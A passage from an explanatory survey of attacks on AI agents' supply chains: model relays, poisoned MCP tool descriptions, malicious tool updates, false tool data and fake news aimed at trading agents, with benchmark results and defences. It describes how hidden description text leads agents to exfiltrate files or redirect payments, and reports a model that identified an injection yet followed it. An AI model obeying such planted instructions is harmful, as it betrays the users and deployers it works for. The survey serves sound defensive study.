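Failing didn't prove that a relay had substituted another model either, because a relay can also lower a model's score by adding instructions. In an early pilot, removing an instruction about refusals raised Claude's score from 6 to 20 out of 40. Results also changed over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated 35 of the comparisons 11 to 18 days later, five were no longer flagged and two were flagged for the first time.

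Four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls even though the request had forbidden them, and 24 of those calls came from a single relay. None did so in the second round. The researchers couldn't tell whether the relay had added the calls or the model had ignored the setting, but a client can protect itself in either case by rejecting any call it did not allow.

Wu and colleagues found a clearer problem in billing. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. The official service counted one question as 36 tokens, while three of these relays counted more than 4,400. Added instructions or false accounting could explain the difference. The researchers could check account balances at six relays, and all six had charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported. One of the six was also one of the five that reported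 extra tokens, so its customers were paying for them. A deployer that checks only the price per token would miss the extra charge.

Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to coding and installation questions. This is consistent with the April study, which found nine malicious relays. If 2.1% of relays tampered with tool calls, a sample of 20 would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none. Wu and colleagues also sent single requests without credentials, which would not have triggered a relay that tampers only during unsupervised coding sessions.

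### Search and data services

Much of this also applies to hosted services that don't use a language model. A reseller can alter search results or exchange rates just as a relay can alter a model's answers. Customers can check the number of searches or data requests they are billed for, as they can with tokens.

MMD needs only a way to score how similar two results are, so it could also be used to audit search. A deployer that buys search through a reseller could send the same queries to the reseller and the original search engine at the same time, then count how many results the two lists share. Last month's results would be a poor reference because the web has changed since then. A deployer that buys directly from the search engine has no reference, because search companies don't publish their indexes the way Meta publishes its models' weights.

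The rank test, API-TAIL and log-probability tracking all rely on a language model's token probabilities, so they can't check a price feed. But an exchange rate has a correct value, so the payments company can compare 1.10 with its bank's rate on every request and catch even one false rate on one invoice. The statistical tests can't catch a single false answer from a model, because they need dozens or hundreds of answers and detect only changes that affect a sizable share of them.

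## Experiments with malicious tools and updates

Researchers can measure what a malicious tool would do by building one and connecting it to an agent in a closed test environment. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, classify these attacks by when the harm enters the tool and how it takes effect. A tool may be harmful when the deployer approves it or become harmful in a later update. The harm may come through text that the model reads, or the tool's own code may do it directly. For the conversion tool in the payments example, the four combinations look like this:

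| | Through text the model reads | Directly by the tool's code |
|---|---|---|
| Present at approval | The description tells the model to send all payments to another account | The tool copies every invoice to a stranger from the first day |
| Added by an update | The vendor adds that instruction after approval | A new version starts copying invoices, with the same description as before |

The postmark-mcp incident was a harmful code update.

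### Instructions in tool descriptions

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which describes two demonstrations on the coding agent Cursor. In the first, the researchers gave Cursor a calculator tool with hidden instructions in its description. When the user asked for a sum, the agent also sent private files to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full inputs.

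In the second demonstration, the agent also had a trusted email tool. The calculator's description changed how the agent used the email tool, so all mail went to the attacker's address even when the user named someone else. This kind of attack works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool. Invariant Labs also warned that a server could add such text after approval, and recommended pinning descriptions and showing them to users in full.

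*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often poisoned tool descriptions work. It ran 1,348 test cases, written for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, on 20 agent set-ups. In each case, the model received the server's genuine tool descriptions, one poisoned description and an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the model followed the poisoned description's instructions by calling a genuine tool, so a log of the tools used would have contained only trusted names.

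On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. The most effective kind of attack, at 46.7%, changed one of the tool's inputs without changing which tool the model chose. In the payments example, the agent would make the requested payment, but to a different account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in under 3% of cases.

MCPTox concludes that more capable models are often more susceptible because they follow instructions better. Its evidence is mixed. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, for example from 14.0% to 41.8% for the smallest. But the rate did not rise steadily with model size. With reasoning on, the second-smallest model had the lowest rate, at 27.1%.

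### Have newer models become more resistant?

Some have improved a lot. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models. They used eleven agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, and one set-up without a framework. The tools really ran, whereas MCPTox only recorded which calls the model requested. The researchers also planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a server to see whether it arrived. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate varied widely between models:

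| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer model did worse. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 trials, far more than any model in MCPTox. In four of the ten attacks that succeeded against Sonnet 5, the model identified the instruction as a prompt injection and then followed it anyway.

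The secret reached the researchers' server in only 12.1% of the successful attacks, or 2.8% of all trials. These figures understate the danger, because in about half of the successes the model called a dummy tool that was not built to send anything. The scenarios also came from published techniques, so the newest models may have seen similar attacks in training and might do worse against new ones.

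Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *COPEX*. Their 25 types of attack succeeded 64.4% of the time on average across nine models, with rates of 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.5% for GPT-5.5. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of attacks. COPEX includes attacks on the client software and the network, some of which work whatever the model does. One of these, which redirects the client's connection, succeeded against every model. But attacks through servers and tools alone succeeded 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, so a deployer shouldn't rely on a good score from a single benchmark.

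Two other studies found uneven progress. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on attacks against a system that lets websites offer tools to agents. Three of the five attacks that relied on a tool's wording succeeded 13 to 18 percentage points less often on the newer models. Attacks that exploited the protocol itself still worked at least 94% of the time. In *INFUSE* (2026), a broader test of prompt injection, 26.3% of attacks worked on GPT-5 and 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4, but 8.4% on the small GPT-5-Nano.

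A model that resists commands may still be persuaded. In an experiment by Badhe and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to choose a skill from a shortlist that included a malicious one. It chose the malicious skill 4.7% of the time when its description contained explicit commands, and 45.6% when it contained made-up endorsements.

The frameworks added little protection. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of them deliberately checked tool descriptions, and attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the twelve set-ups. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects a new tool that has the same name as an existing one. The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain said its library was the wrong place for validation. Microsoft said that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its documentation describes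 these servers as trusted.

### Harmful code in a new tool

A tool with a harmless description can also contain harmful code. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used language models to write tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as stealing files, deleting records and adding false entries to an agent's memory. They produced 1,300 small malicious tools and inserted the same kinds of code into 5,727 real ones. They ran 130 of the altered tools, and all of them carried out the harmful behaviour while still doing their advertised job. With commercial models, writing a malicious tool cost between one and four cents, and the models' safety training did not prevent it.

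The researchers then tested six scanners. VirusTotal missed nearly all the malicious tools. When a tool was counted as malicious if any scanner flagged it, the combined scanners classified 81.4% of the samples correctly. Flagging every sample would have scored higher, because 86% of them were malicious. The combined scanners also flagged about two-thirds of the harmless code repositories, so a deployer using them would have to investigate most of the harmless tools it wanted to install.

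### A harmful update to an approved tool

Kan and colleagues tested harmful updates in seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Their main test had three steps:

1. The agent's framework installed a harmless tool that tidies the formatting of a document, after an automated code review had approved it.
2. The researchers replaced it with a new version that had the same name, description and input format. The framework loaded this version without another review.
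3. A user asked the agent to tidy a document. The tool returned the correct text, but during the same call it also sent a planted credential to a test server, placed an order through a test service or overwrote a research note.

Across all the tests of this attack, the unauthorised operation succeeded in 97.6% of runs and the agent completed the user's task in 95.9%. In the main test, the figures were 100.0% and 99.6%. The failures were not evidence that the model resisted the attack. For example, in 33 runs with a tool that calculates statistics, the model supplied badly formatted data, so the tool neither calculated the statistics nor carried out the unauthorised operation.

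Updates that instead added instructions to the tool's description succeeded only 20.2% of the time in the main test, because the model had to decide to make an extra call. The framework seemed to affect that decision. With the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 runs and OpenCode made it in none. The researchers tested only GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek models, so the 20.2% rate is weak evidence of how Claude or GPT models would respond. The results for the code update should apply more readily to those models, since the model only has to call the tool as usual.

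To see whether the timing mattered, the researchers also submitted the harmful versions for approval at the start. The automated review blocked harmful code in all 105 rounds of tests and harmful text in 95 of 105. But the researchers had added this review themselves. A deployer that installs tools without one could be exposed from the first day.

In all of these experiments, the attacker already controls a tool the deployer has approved, so the success rates measure the harm after that point, not how likely an attacker is to gain control. Suppose, for illustration, that each tool has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of coming under an attacker's control. At a 97.6% success rate, a deployer with thirty such tools would have about a 3% chance per year of an unauthorised operation. Because the success rate is so close to 100%, this estimate depends almost entirely on the chance that an attacker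 gains control of a tool, which the registry censuses do not provide.

### Why the model can't notice

Birhan and colleagues write the information available to the model at step t as

c_t = (h, p, S_t, R_≤t)

Here h is the system's fixed instructions, p is the user's task, S_t is the set of tool descriptions and input formats, and R_≤t is all the tool results so far. The model chooses its next action using only c_t. Anything else that happens on the client, the server or the network is beyond what Birhan and colleagues call the observation boundary.

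Suppose an update makes the conversion tool send a copy of each invoice to a stranger while still returning $55,040. All four parts of c_t are the same as they would be without the update, so the model has no basis for acting differently, and neither would a more capable one.

*SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for any checker that sees only a tool's output. Suppose half of the runs are clean and half are compromised, but the outputs are identical. Given the same output, the checker raises an alarm with the same probability q whether the run is clean or compromised. It is therefore right about compromised runs with probability q and about clean runs with probability 1 − q, so its overall accuracy is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, no better than a coin toss. To do better, it needs other evidence, such as the tool's code or a record of what the tool did while running.

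### Checking the update itself

Kan and colleagues tested three ways to get that evidence. The simplest is an integrity check. Pinning by hash blocks every harmful update, but it also blocks every bug fix until somebody approves it, so the researchers tried blocking only large changes. On their scale, where higher scores mean bigger changes, the three harmful updates scored 145, 156 and 233, while 40 legitimate updates scored between 1 and 221. A threshold strict enough to block all three harmful updates also blocked 22 of the legitimate ones.

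Code review by a language model stopped 98.3% of the harmful updates when the code was readable, but only 6.7% when it wasn't. A deployer could refuse all unreadable code. One scanner in the study, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, effectively did so and blocked all three harmful packages, but it also blocked all 20 legitimate updates with unreadable code. That might be acceptable for a company with a few open-source tools, but not for one that depends on vendors who keep their code private.

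Runtime auditing, which means running the new version in isolation and recording what it does, gave the best results. The auditor raised an alarm in all 30 tests of harmful versions and none of the 30 tests of harmless ones, whether or not the code was readable. However, an audit can reveal only what the tool does during the test, and some harmful versions that the researchers designed to stay inactive passed. Kan and colleagues consider wider auditing time-consuming, since each audit took about 113 seconds, compared with 18 for a code review. But the model fees were under one cent per audit, so a deployer with thirty tools could easily afford to audit every update several times.

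### Choosing between tools with the same output

Sometimes the agent itself chooses which tool to use. Xu and colleagues based their experiment on a real case in which somebody posted a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a program that removes personal information from text, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The copy also installed software that stole data.

In the experiment, an agent had to complete a task, such as redacting a document, and could choose from three programs with similar names. All three produced the same correct output, but one, the counterfeit, also did something forbidden, such as sending data elsewhere. The harmful code was already there when the program was approved, and the agent could find it by reading the code of all three programs before running any.

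Agents ran the counterfeit far more often when it was listed first. In the first study, with four models, they ran it in 27 of 60 trials when it was first and in none of 120 when it was second or third. In all 27 failures, the agent had inspected only one program. In a larger test of 20 models, agents ran the counterfeit in 162 of 500 trials when it came first and in 5 of 1,000 when it came later. A registry's search ranking could therefore affect which code an agent runs, even though the ranking has nothing to do with safety.

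Telling agents to compare all three programs cut failures from 27 in 60 trials to none. The instruction helped less when the main program loaded the harmful code only through another file, where failures fell from 31 in 108 trials to 6 in 108. It made almost no difference on two new kinds of task, with 26 failures in 60 trials without it and 25 in 60 with it.

Seven of the 20 models never ran the counterfeit when two safe programs were also available. When Xu and colleagues removed the safe programs, these seven models ran the counterfeit in 55 of 175 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol ran it in 3 of 25 trials and Kimi K3 in 14 of 25. Their earlier perfect scores depended partly on having a safe alternative, and a deployer that needs an unusual tool may find only one program that provides it.

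### Limiting what a tool can do

Sandboxing means running a tool in an isolated environment with access only to the files and network connections the deployer allows. Without it, an installed tool usually has the same access as the agent. Hu and colleagues point out that this access can include the agent's memory, its documents and the user's passwords.

A tool that tidies text doesn't need access to files or the network. If Kan and colleagues had run theirs without that access, all three attacks would have failed, even if nobody had detected the update. They recommend restricting access in this way and tying approval to a hash of the code and its dependencies, so that any change requires a new review.

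Some tools need the same access that an attacker would use. An email tool has to send email, so a sandbox that allowed postmark-mcp to work would also have let it copy messages to its developer, unless the deployer had restricted the recipients. A sandbox also can't stop a tool from returning a wrong total. When a tool runs on a vendor's server, the deployer can still limit what the agent sends to it. The conversion tool needs only the amount and the exchange rate, so the agent doesn't have to send the whole invoice.

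Defences against attacks through tool descriptions have to limit the agent's own actions. Sandboxing the poisoned tool doesn't stop these attacks, because the agent carries them out with its other, genuine tools. Badhe and colleagues tested a monitor that checks each tool call against a set of rules and tracks where sensitive data goes. In a simulation with four dummy tools, it blocked 200 of 250 harmful sequences of calls, including all 50 unauthorised deletions. In the other 50 sequences, the monitor lost track of the data before it left.

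The payments agent needs a simpler rule. A program outside the model could block any payment to an account that a person hasn't approved for that supplier. This would stop a payment to an attacker's account whether the account number came from a poisoned description, a hijacked relay or a false notice on the web.

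## Experiments with false data

A rule that blocks payments to unapproved accounts won't protect the payments agent from a false exchange rate, because the money still goes to the right supplier. Several research groups have studied this kind of failure by giving agents a working tool whose output is plausible but false and contains no instructions. The agents usually accepted the false data. They did better when they received evidence that contradicted it, but they seldom looked for such evidence themselves.

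### Planted documents

The best-known early experiment of this kind, PoisonedRAG, attacked retrieval. The researchers chose a wrong answer to each of a set of questions, then planted texts supporting those answers among the documents that a model searched. For such an attack to work, the search has to return the planted text, and the text then has to lead the model to the wrong answer:

P(success) = P(text is retrieved) × P(wrong answer if it is retrieved)

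*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time, so each step of the attack must have worked at least that often.

Wang and Saxena (2026) point out in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that attacks of this kind need permission to write to the document collection, and that the attacker tailors the text to a question known in advance. An outsider who can only publish on the web therefore has a harder task. But Wang and Saxena also cite a study in which articles written by a language model entered a collection of crawled news and shifted the predictions of forecasting systems that searched it.

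Retrieving fake news doesn't always change an agent's decision, however. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) mixed fake articles into the Bitcoin news that a trading agent searched. With one existing method of writing fake news, 73% of the items the agent retrieved were fake, but its decision changed on only 15% of days. With the researchers' own method, 69% were fake and the decision changed on 26.67% of days.

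### A correct table and a false result

Suppose an agent has to find out which store had the highest revenue. It calls a tool that reads a sales table, where Store B is highest with $450,000, but the agent receives "Store A, $450,000". The amount is reasonable and the tool reports no error. The agent could still find the right answer by reading the table's rows.

The example comes from Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, who released a benchmark called ToxicBench in September. A program sits between the tool and the agent. The tool runs normally, and the program alters the result before the agent sees it. Tao and Yin ran each task with and without the alteration, keeping the model, the data and the agent framework the same. They used 118 tasks and a GPT model:

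| Framework | Success with true results | Success with false results | Fall (percentage points) | Runs in which the agent received a false result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 | 86% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 | 74% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 | 86% |

The drops of 26 to 39 points understate the effect of a false result, because in some runs the agent never made a call that the program could alter. Assuming those runs were unaffected, success among the runs that received a false result fell by about 30 points for AutoGen and about 53 points for smolagents.

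The drop also varied by model. On a smaller set of numerical tasks, averaged over the same frameworks, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 99% to 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 99% to 78%. Newer models have since replaced both.

Success also depended on the kind of error. Across models and frameworks, agents succeeded on 96% of tasks when the program exchanged the meanings of two columns, but on only 59% when it swapped labels, as in the store example. Checking whether an amount is plausible can't catch a swapped label, because the amount is correct.

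Tao and Yin wrote most of the tables themselves, and these have only 3 to 12 rows. An agent could read a whole table in one call, so recovering from an error should be easier than in a large company database. Tao and Yin also designed each error to change the answer, so the results measure how agents respond to harmful errors, not how often tools make them.

### Checking without better evidence

A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the agent accepted the first result or tried to check it. Tao and Yin therefore also examined what each agent did after receiving a false result. In the store example, their main categories work like this:

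| What the agent does after receiving "Store A" | Category |
|---|---|
| Answers "Store A" without questioning or checking the result | Blind compliance |
| Runs a new, relevant query but still answers "Store A" | Validated poison adoption |
| Questions or checks the result, then answers "Store B" | Recovery |

A vague remark that the result may need verification doesn't count as questioning or checking it. In the runs with false results, blind compliance ranged from 27% with AutoGen to 53% with smolagents.

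A second attempt seemed to solve the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of the tasks in the altered setting in one attempt. Running the agent again from scratch and using the second answer raised this to 100%. Giving the second run the first answer and telling it to check that answer achieved only 90%, but adding a checklist of things to look for, such as units and labels, raised this to 97%.

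But the program altered only one result per task in this test, so the second run could succeed by asking again. That would help with a momentary fault but not with a feed that stays wrong. In a further 1,572 runs, the program could also alter later results. The agents adopted the false answer after a check in 101 of these runs, and in 78 of those 101, every relevant check had returned false data.

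Tao and Yin then separated the act of checking from the evidence it produces. They wrote 24 questions about three public datasets, which cover penguins, cars and bicycle hire, and ran the test in three steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a false result for each question. It gave the wrong answer all 24 times.
2. The researchers either restarted the agent with no record of the first attempt (a retry) or showed it the full record and asked it to review its answer.
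3. The agent received a new result for the same calculation, which was either true or false.

They ran each combination twice per question, which gave 48 runs:

| | New result true | New result false |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 48 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |
| Review | 47 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |

The agent did almost equally well whether it retried or reviewed, and its success depended on whether the new evidence was good. In the one failure with a true result, the agent reached its limit on model requests while paging through the raw data.

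The agents with false results could have found the right answers, because the researchers had falsified only the requested figure and left the raw rows and all other calculations correct. For example, an agent with a false average could have asked for the total and the count, then divided one by the other. None of the 96 runs with false new results completed such a check, although the instructions warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate. Ten of the 48 review runs with true new results did, perhaps because the new figure contradicted the old one. When both figures were false, they agreed, so the agent had less reason to investigate.

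In a milder version of the first step, each result contained the figure three times and only one copy was false. The agent answered 20 of the 24 questions correctly. A benchmark that leaves a correct copy in the result can therefore make agents look much more careful than they are.

This experiment used one small model and fixed the first call in advance, so a stronger agent might examine the raw rows more often, but it would still need access to them. The payments agent can't see the trades behind its exchange-rate feed, and if it queries the feed again, it will probably get 1.21 again.

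### False records in a company's database

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested false data in a working knowledge graph, a database that stores things and the links between them. The graph had about 42 million entries describing a large body of software. Developers' agents query it through MCP to learn, for example, which function calls another.

In the main test, the agent had to say whether a piece of code was protected against SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data. Given the genuine records, the agent said it could not confirm any protection. The researchers then added three false entries, including one for a function that supposedly made users' input safe but did not exist in the code. The agent followed the links correctly and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

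The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 trials each. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. In a second scenario, they accepted a false record of a software package in all 270 trials. Most of these trials used a stand-in tool that always returned the same false data, but a repeat of the main test with a live database gave consistent results.

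Two raters classified each answer as trusting, sceptical or mixed. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers were mixed because they accepted that the protection existed but added caveats. The headline result of 269 out of 269 uses inclusive scoring, which counts these answers as acceptance. Under strict scoring, only trusting answers count, so Sonnet 4.6's rate falls to 80% and the total to 263 of 269, or 97.8%.

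Inclusive scoring makes more sense for an agent that acts on its conclusions, because a payment goes through even if the agent adds a caveat. *Oracle Poisoning* uses inclusive scoring, and so does *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which measures how planted web content affects recommendations. The latter counts an investment as endorsed even if the agent also suggests consulting a financial adviser. If a person reads the answer before anything happens, strict scoring may be more informative, since a specific caveat could prompt that person to check.

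### When the models resisted

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much more likely to accept false records that looked plausible. None of the three accepted a function with an obviously suspicious name. They accepted functions with a reasonable name but other wrong details in 15% to 32% of trials, and functions whose details all looked right in every trial. The paper describes these rates as strict, but the 100% for Sonnet 4.6 is the inclusive figure, so that model's increase between the last two conditions is somewhat smaller than it appears.

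The models also resisted false records when the content was dangerous. In another scenario, the records presented insecure code as the company's usual practice, and the models trusted them in only 0% to 20% of trials. They recognised the code as bad, but this doesn't mean they had checked where the records came from. Similarly, the payments agent might reject a rate of 12.1 dollars per euro but accept a false rate of 1.21 because it looks normal.

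Acceptance depended heavily on how the question was worded. The main test asked directly whether the code was protected. When the researchers asked for a general analysis of the code's security instead, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers attribute the drop to hedging, so the lower rates are not evidence that the models detected the false records. The payments agent's task is closer to the direct question, because the agent has to choose a rate before it can pay.

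One model, GPT-5.1, never accepted the false records when the researchers pasted them into the user's message, but always did when they came from a tool. A deployer that tests its agent by pasting false text into a prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent would also reject false data from a tool.

General instructions to treat all outside data as potentially compromised had no measurable effect. The researchers also asked the models to reconsider their answers and look for unreliable evidence, without saying what might be wrong. The models then raised concerns about true records as often as false ones, so the concerns wouldn't help a deployer tell them apart. Sonnet 4.6 raised concerns 100% of the time for both kinds of record, GPT-5-mini 96.7% and Gemini 73.3%.

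Contradictory evidence worked much better. When a second tool searched the source code and reported that the function didn't exist, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini never simply trusted the graph in ten trials each, while GPT-5-mini simply trusted it in two of eight. But the evidence had to contradict the graph directly. In a separate test, the company's work records didn't mention the function, and the agent dismissed the omission because such records don't cover every code change.

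This attack requires permission to change the database. Agents often connect through a shared account that has this permission, and giving them read-only access prevents an attacker from using them to change records. Read-only access doesn't help if the false records come from the software that fills the database or from an outside vendor. The study also covered only one database and included no comparison with human reviewers, who might have believed the same records.

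### Fake news and trading agents

Trading is a convenient test because a decision to buy, sell or hold is easy to record. It is also a real use of AI agents, as Wang and Saxena note that Robinhood, Interactive Brokers and Public.com now let customers connect agents to their accounts.

In an October 2026 experiment, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini received market data and news for one of 15 US stocks, then chose an action and the number of shares to trade. The researchers added one invented item to the news and counted the attack as successful if the action or the quantity changed. Invented information changed the decision in 62% of 3,750 runs. Orders to the agent or attempts to override its rules changed the decision in 14% of 3,000 runs.

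Ordinary randomness can't explain the changes, because the agent never changed its decision in 150 repeat runs without an invented item. This kind of control matters because leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time in tests cited in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues.

The 62% covers five kinds of invented item, one of which also told the agent to rely only on the figures supplied. The 79% rate for plain false facts, such as a report that a chief executive had been arrested, is therefore a better measure of false data without an instruction. The researchers had also labelled every invented item as adversarial, which should have made the agent more suspicious. In a follow-up with another model, the attacks never worked with the label, but 46% worked when the same items appeared unlabelled among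 real news.

Removing a named source or a mark of urgency from some false reports cut their success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. The agent was responding to signs of credibility that it had no way to verify. Filtering out reports with these signs would not work, because real news has them too.

Other evidence in the prompt sometimes kept false data from changing the agent's decision. A panel of false technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would otherwise have bought and the real indicators supported buying. False facts were harder to outweigh and changed every decision to buy.

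Wang and Saxena also tried stronger models. GPT-4o resisted some kinds of attack completely, but false facts still succeeded 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. Having several agents debate the decision left the attack success rate at 74%. In a hierarchy, where other agents report to one that makes the decision, the rate was 9%. They stress that a defence also has to be judged by how often it rejects true news.

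The main test covered 15 stocks on a single trading day, and all the models are old by the standards of late 2026. The main agent made its decision in one step and could not look for a second report. The results show that a model will act on a convincing false report if that is all it has, but an agent that can search might do better.

### Changed decisions and lost money

Changing an agent's decisions doesn't always reduce its returns. Liu and colleagues ran their Bitcoin agent on 60 trading days in March and April 2023. Their fake news changed 16 of the 60 decisions, but the agent's return fell only from 23.5% to 22.27%. With fake news from three other methods, the agent returned between 40% and 53%, more than it had without any fake news. In a short simulation, a few lucky trades can easily outweigh the effect of the attack.

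Besides giving the agent false news, Liu and colleagues altered its instructions to induce biases such as overconfidence, which someone who controls only a news feed could not do. Without the altered instructions, 14 decisions changed instead of 16. The results tables include no control for random variation between runs, so some of these changes may be unrelated to the false news. Giving the agent a summary of past price movements reduced the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11.

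Ren and colleagues misreport one of these results. They write that 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, but 69% is the share of retrieved items that were fake.

Their survey describes other experiments with very different losses. The median loss from a successful attack on a team of trading agents was zero, so a deployer that investigates only after a loss would miss most of the compromised decisions. In another experiment, researchers tampered with an agent's stored information about its own state, and the agent lost 61% of its money.

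Tao and Yin cite *Sell Me This Stock*, a 2026 study of financial agents that received manipulated tool data. It found that an agent's recommendations do not necessarily improve when it checks its own work or detects the manipulation. The agent also needs the correct data to make a sound recommendation.

### True information in a misleading form

Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered a single day's headlines without changing the facts, by adding hidden text or replacing letters with others that look the same. A person would have seen nothing unusual. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average, and by 17.7 points in the worst case. The language models only judged whether the news was good or bad, and a trading system combined their judgments with a separate price forecast, so the experiment tested how models read headlines more than how an agent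 makes decisions. A deployer could block much of this kind of attack by replacing unusual characters and removing hidden text before the model reads the news.

*Market Signal Injection*, another experiment in the survey, tested an attack that is harder to defend against. A rival changed the prices that agents set for a seller by altering the format of the numbers they read, the order in which competitors appeared or the commentary around them. Every price the agents read was still true, so checking the figures against a second source would not have exposed the attack.

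## Vendor incentives: theory, market experiments and contracts

A vendor can mislead an agent without breaking in, because the agent already calls its tool and reads its answers. The vendor can exaggerate what the tool does, put paying customers first in search results, round totals in its own favour or serve a cheaper model than it advertises, as audits suggest some relays do. Its certificates and signatures remain valid even when it does these things. Economists studied this kind of problem long before AI agents existed.

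### Lemons and cheap talk

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explains how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. His main example was used cars, but the argument also works for tools. Suppose two vendors offer currency conversion. One pays for live market rates, so each call costs it 8 cents. The other copies old rates from a website, at 1 cent a call. A deployer would pay up to 10 cents a call for the first tool and 4 cents for the second, but can't tell them apart. If either tool is equally likely to be the good one, a call is worth

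½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 cents

At that price the good vendor loses a cent on every call, so it leaves. The deployer then knows the remaining tool is the poor one and will pay at most 4 cents. Both sides would have gained from trading the good tool at 9 cents. If there are many vendors and a share p of them are good, a call is worth 4 + 6p cents on average, so the good vendors can stay only if they make up at least two-thirds of the market.

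The good vendor could advertise its live rates, but the poor vendor can make the same claim. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk conveys less information as the two sides' interests diverge. In their standard example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, such as a tool's reliability. The receiver wants to act on the true number, but the sender wants the receiver to act on a number that is higher by b.

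With b = 0.1, the sender can credibly say only whether the number is below or above 0.3. A receiver who hears "below" assumes 0.15, the middle of that range, and a receiver who hears "above" assumes 0.65. A sender whose true number is 0.3 would like the receiver to act on 0.4, which is halfway between those two values, so it has no preference between the messages. Senders with lower numbers prefer "below" and those with higher numbers prefer "above", so nobody gains by lying. The dividing line is at ½ − 2b. When b reaches ¼, the line reaches zero and no message is credible.

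A vendor that is paid for every call is an extreme case, because it wants the agent to choose its tool however bad the tool is. Agents still give weight to the praise in tool descriptions, although a reader who understood this incentive would ignore it.

### Praise in tool listings

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested five real tools for each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasting. A language model rewrote one tool's name and description over ten rounds, with feedback on how often an agent picked it. Before the rewrites, an agent picked each tool about 20% of the time. The best rewrites raised the chosen tool's rate to 81.6% on average for DeepSeek's model, and to between 34% and 74% for the other five models.

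Adding the same few unsupported endorsements to every description was simpler than rewriting it and worked better on five of the six models. Grok 3 Mini picked the endorsed tools 89.5% of the time, but only about 23% of the time when it first paraphrased the descriptions in neutral language. This defence was weaker against the full rewrites. DeepSeek's model still picked the rewritten tools 48.6% of the time, perhaps because they kept their new names. The study assumes the competing tools are equally capable, so it measures business lost by rivals and not harm to deployers.

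Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested whether praise can also lead an agent to a tool that can't do the job. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, each chose between two tools. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of the picks by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised that share no more than a single superlative did.

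Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had. Both made more mistakes with numerical limits, such as when the task might need an email to 120 people but the praised tool allowed only three recipients. When a tool's limit was too low, praise raised nano's rate of picking it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%.

The models also favored the first listing, picking it 72 points more often than the second when the two were identical. Larger or more careful agents may do better. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that a listing's rank affected the models less than it affects people. Rank influenced the models' final choice mainly when they used little reasoning.

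Vendors have a strong reason to add praise even though they can't all gain from it. Wang estimates that it multiplies the odds of nano picking a tool by about 23. With two otherwise equal tools, a vendor's share of the picks would be:

| | Rival's listing is plain | Rival's listing has praise |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's listing is plain | 50% | 4% |
| Vendor's listing has praise | 96% | 50% |

The vendor gains 46 percentage points by adding praise, whether or not its rival does the same. If both add it, each returns to 50% and the agent has no new information.

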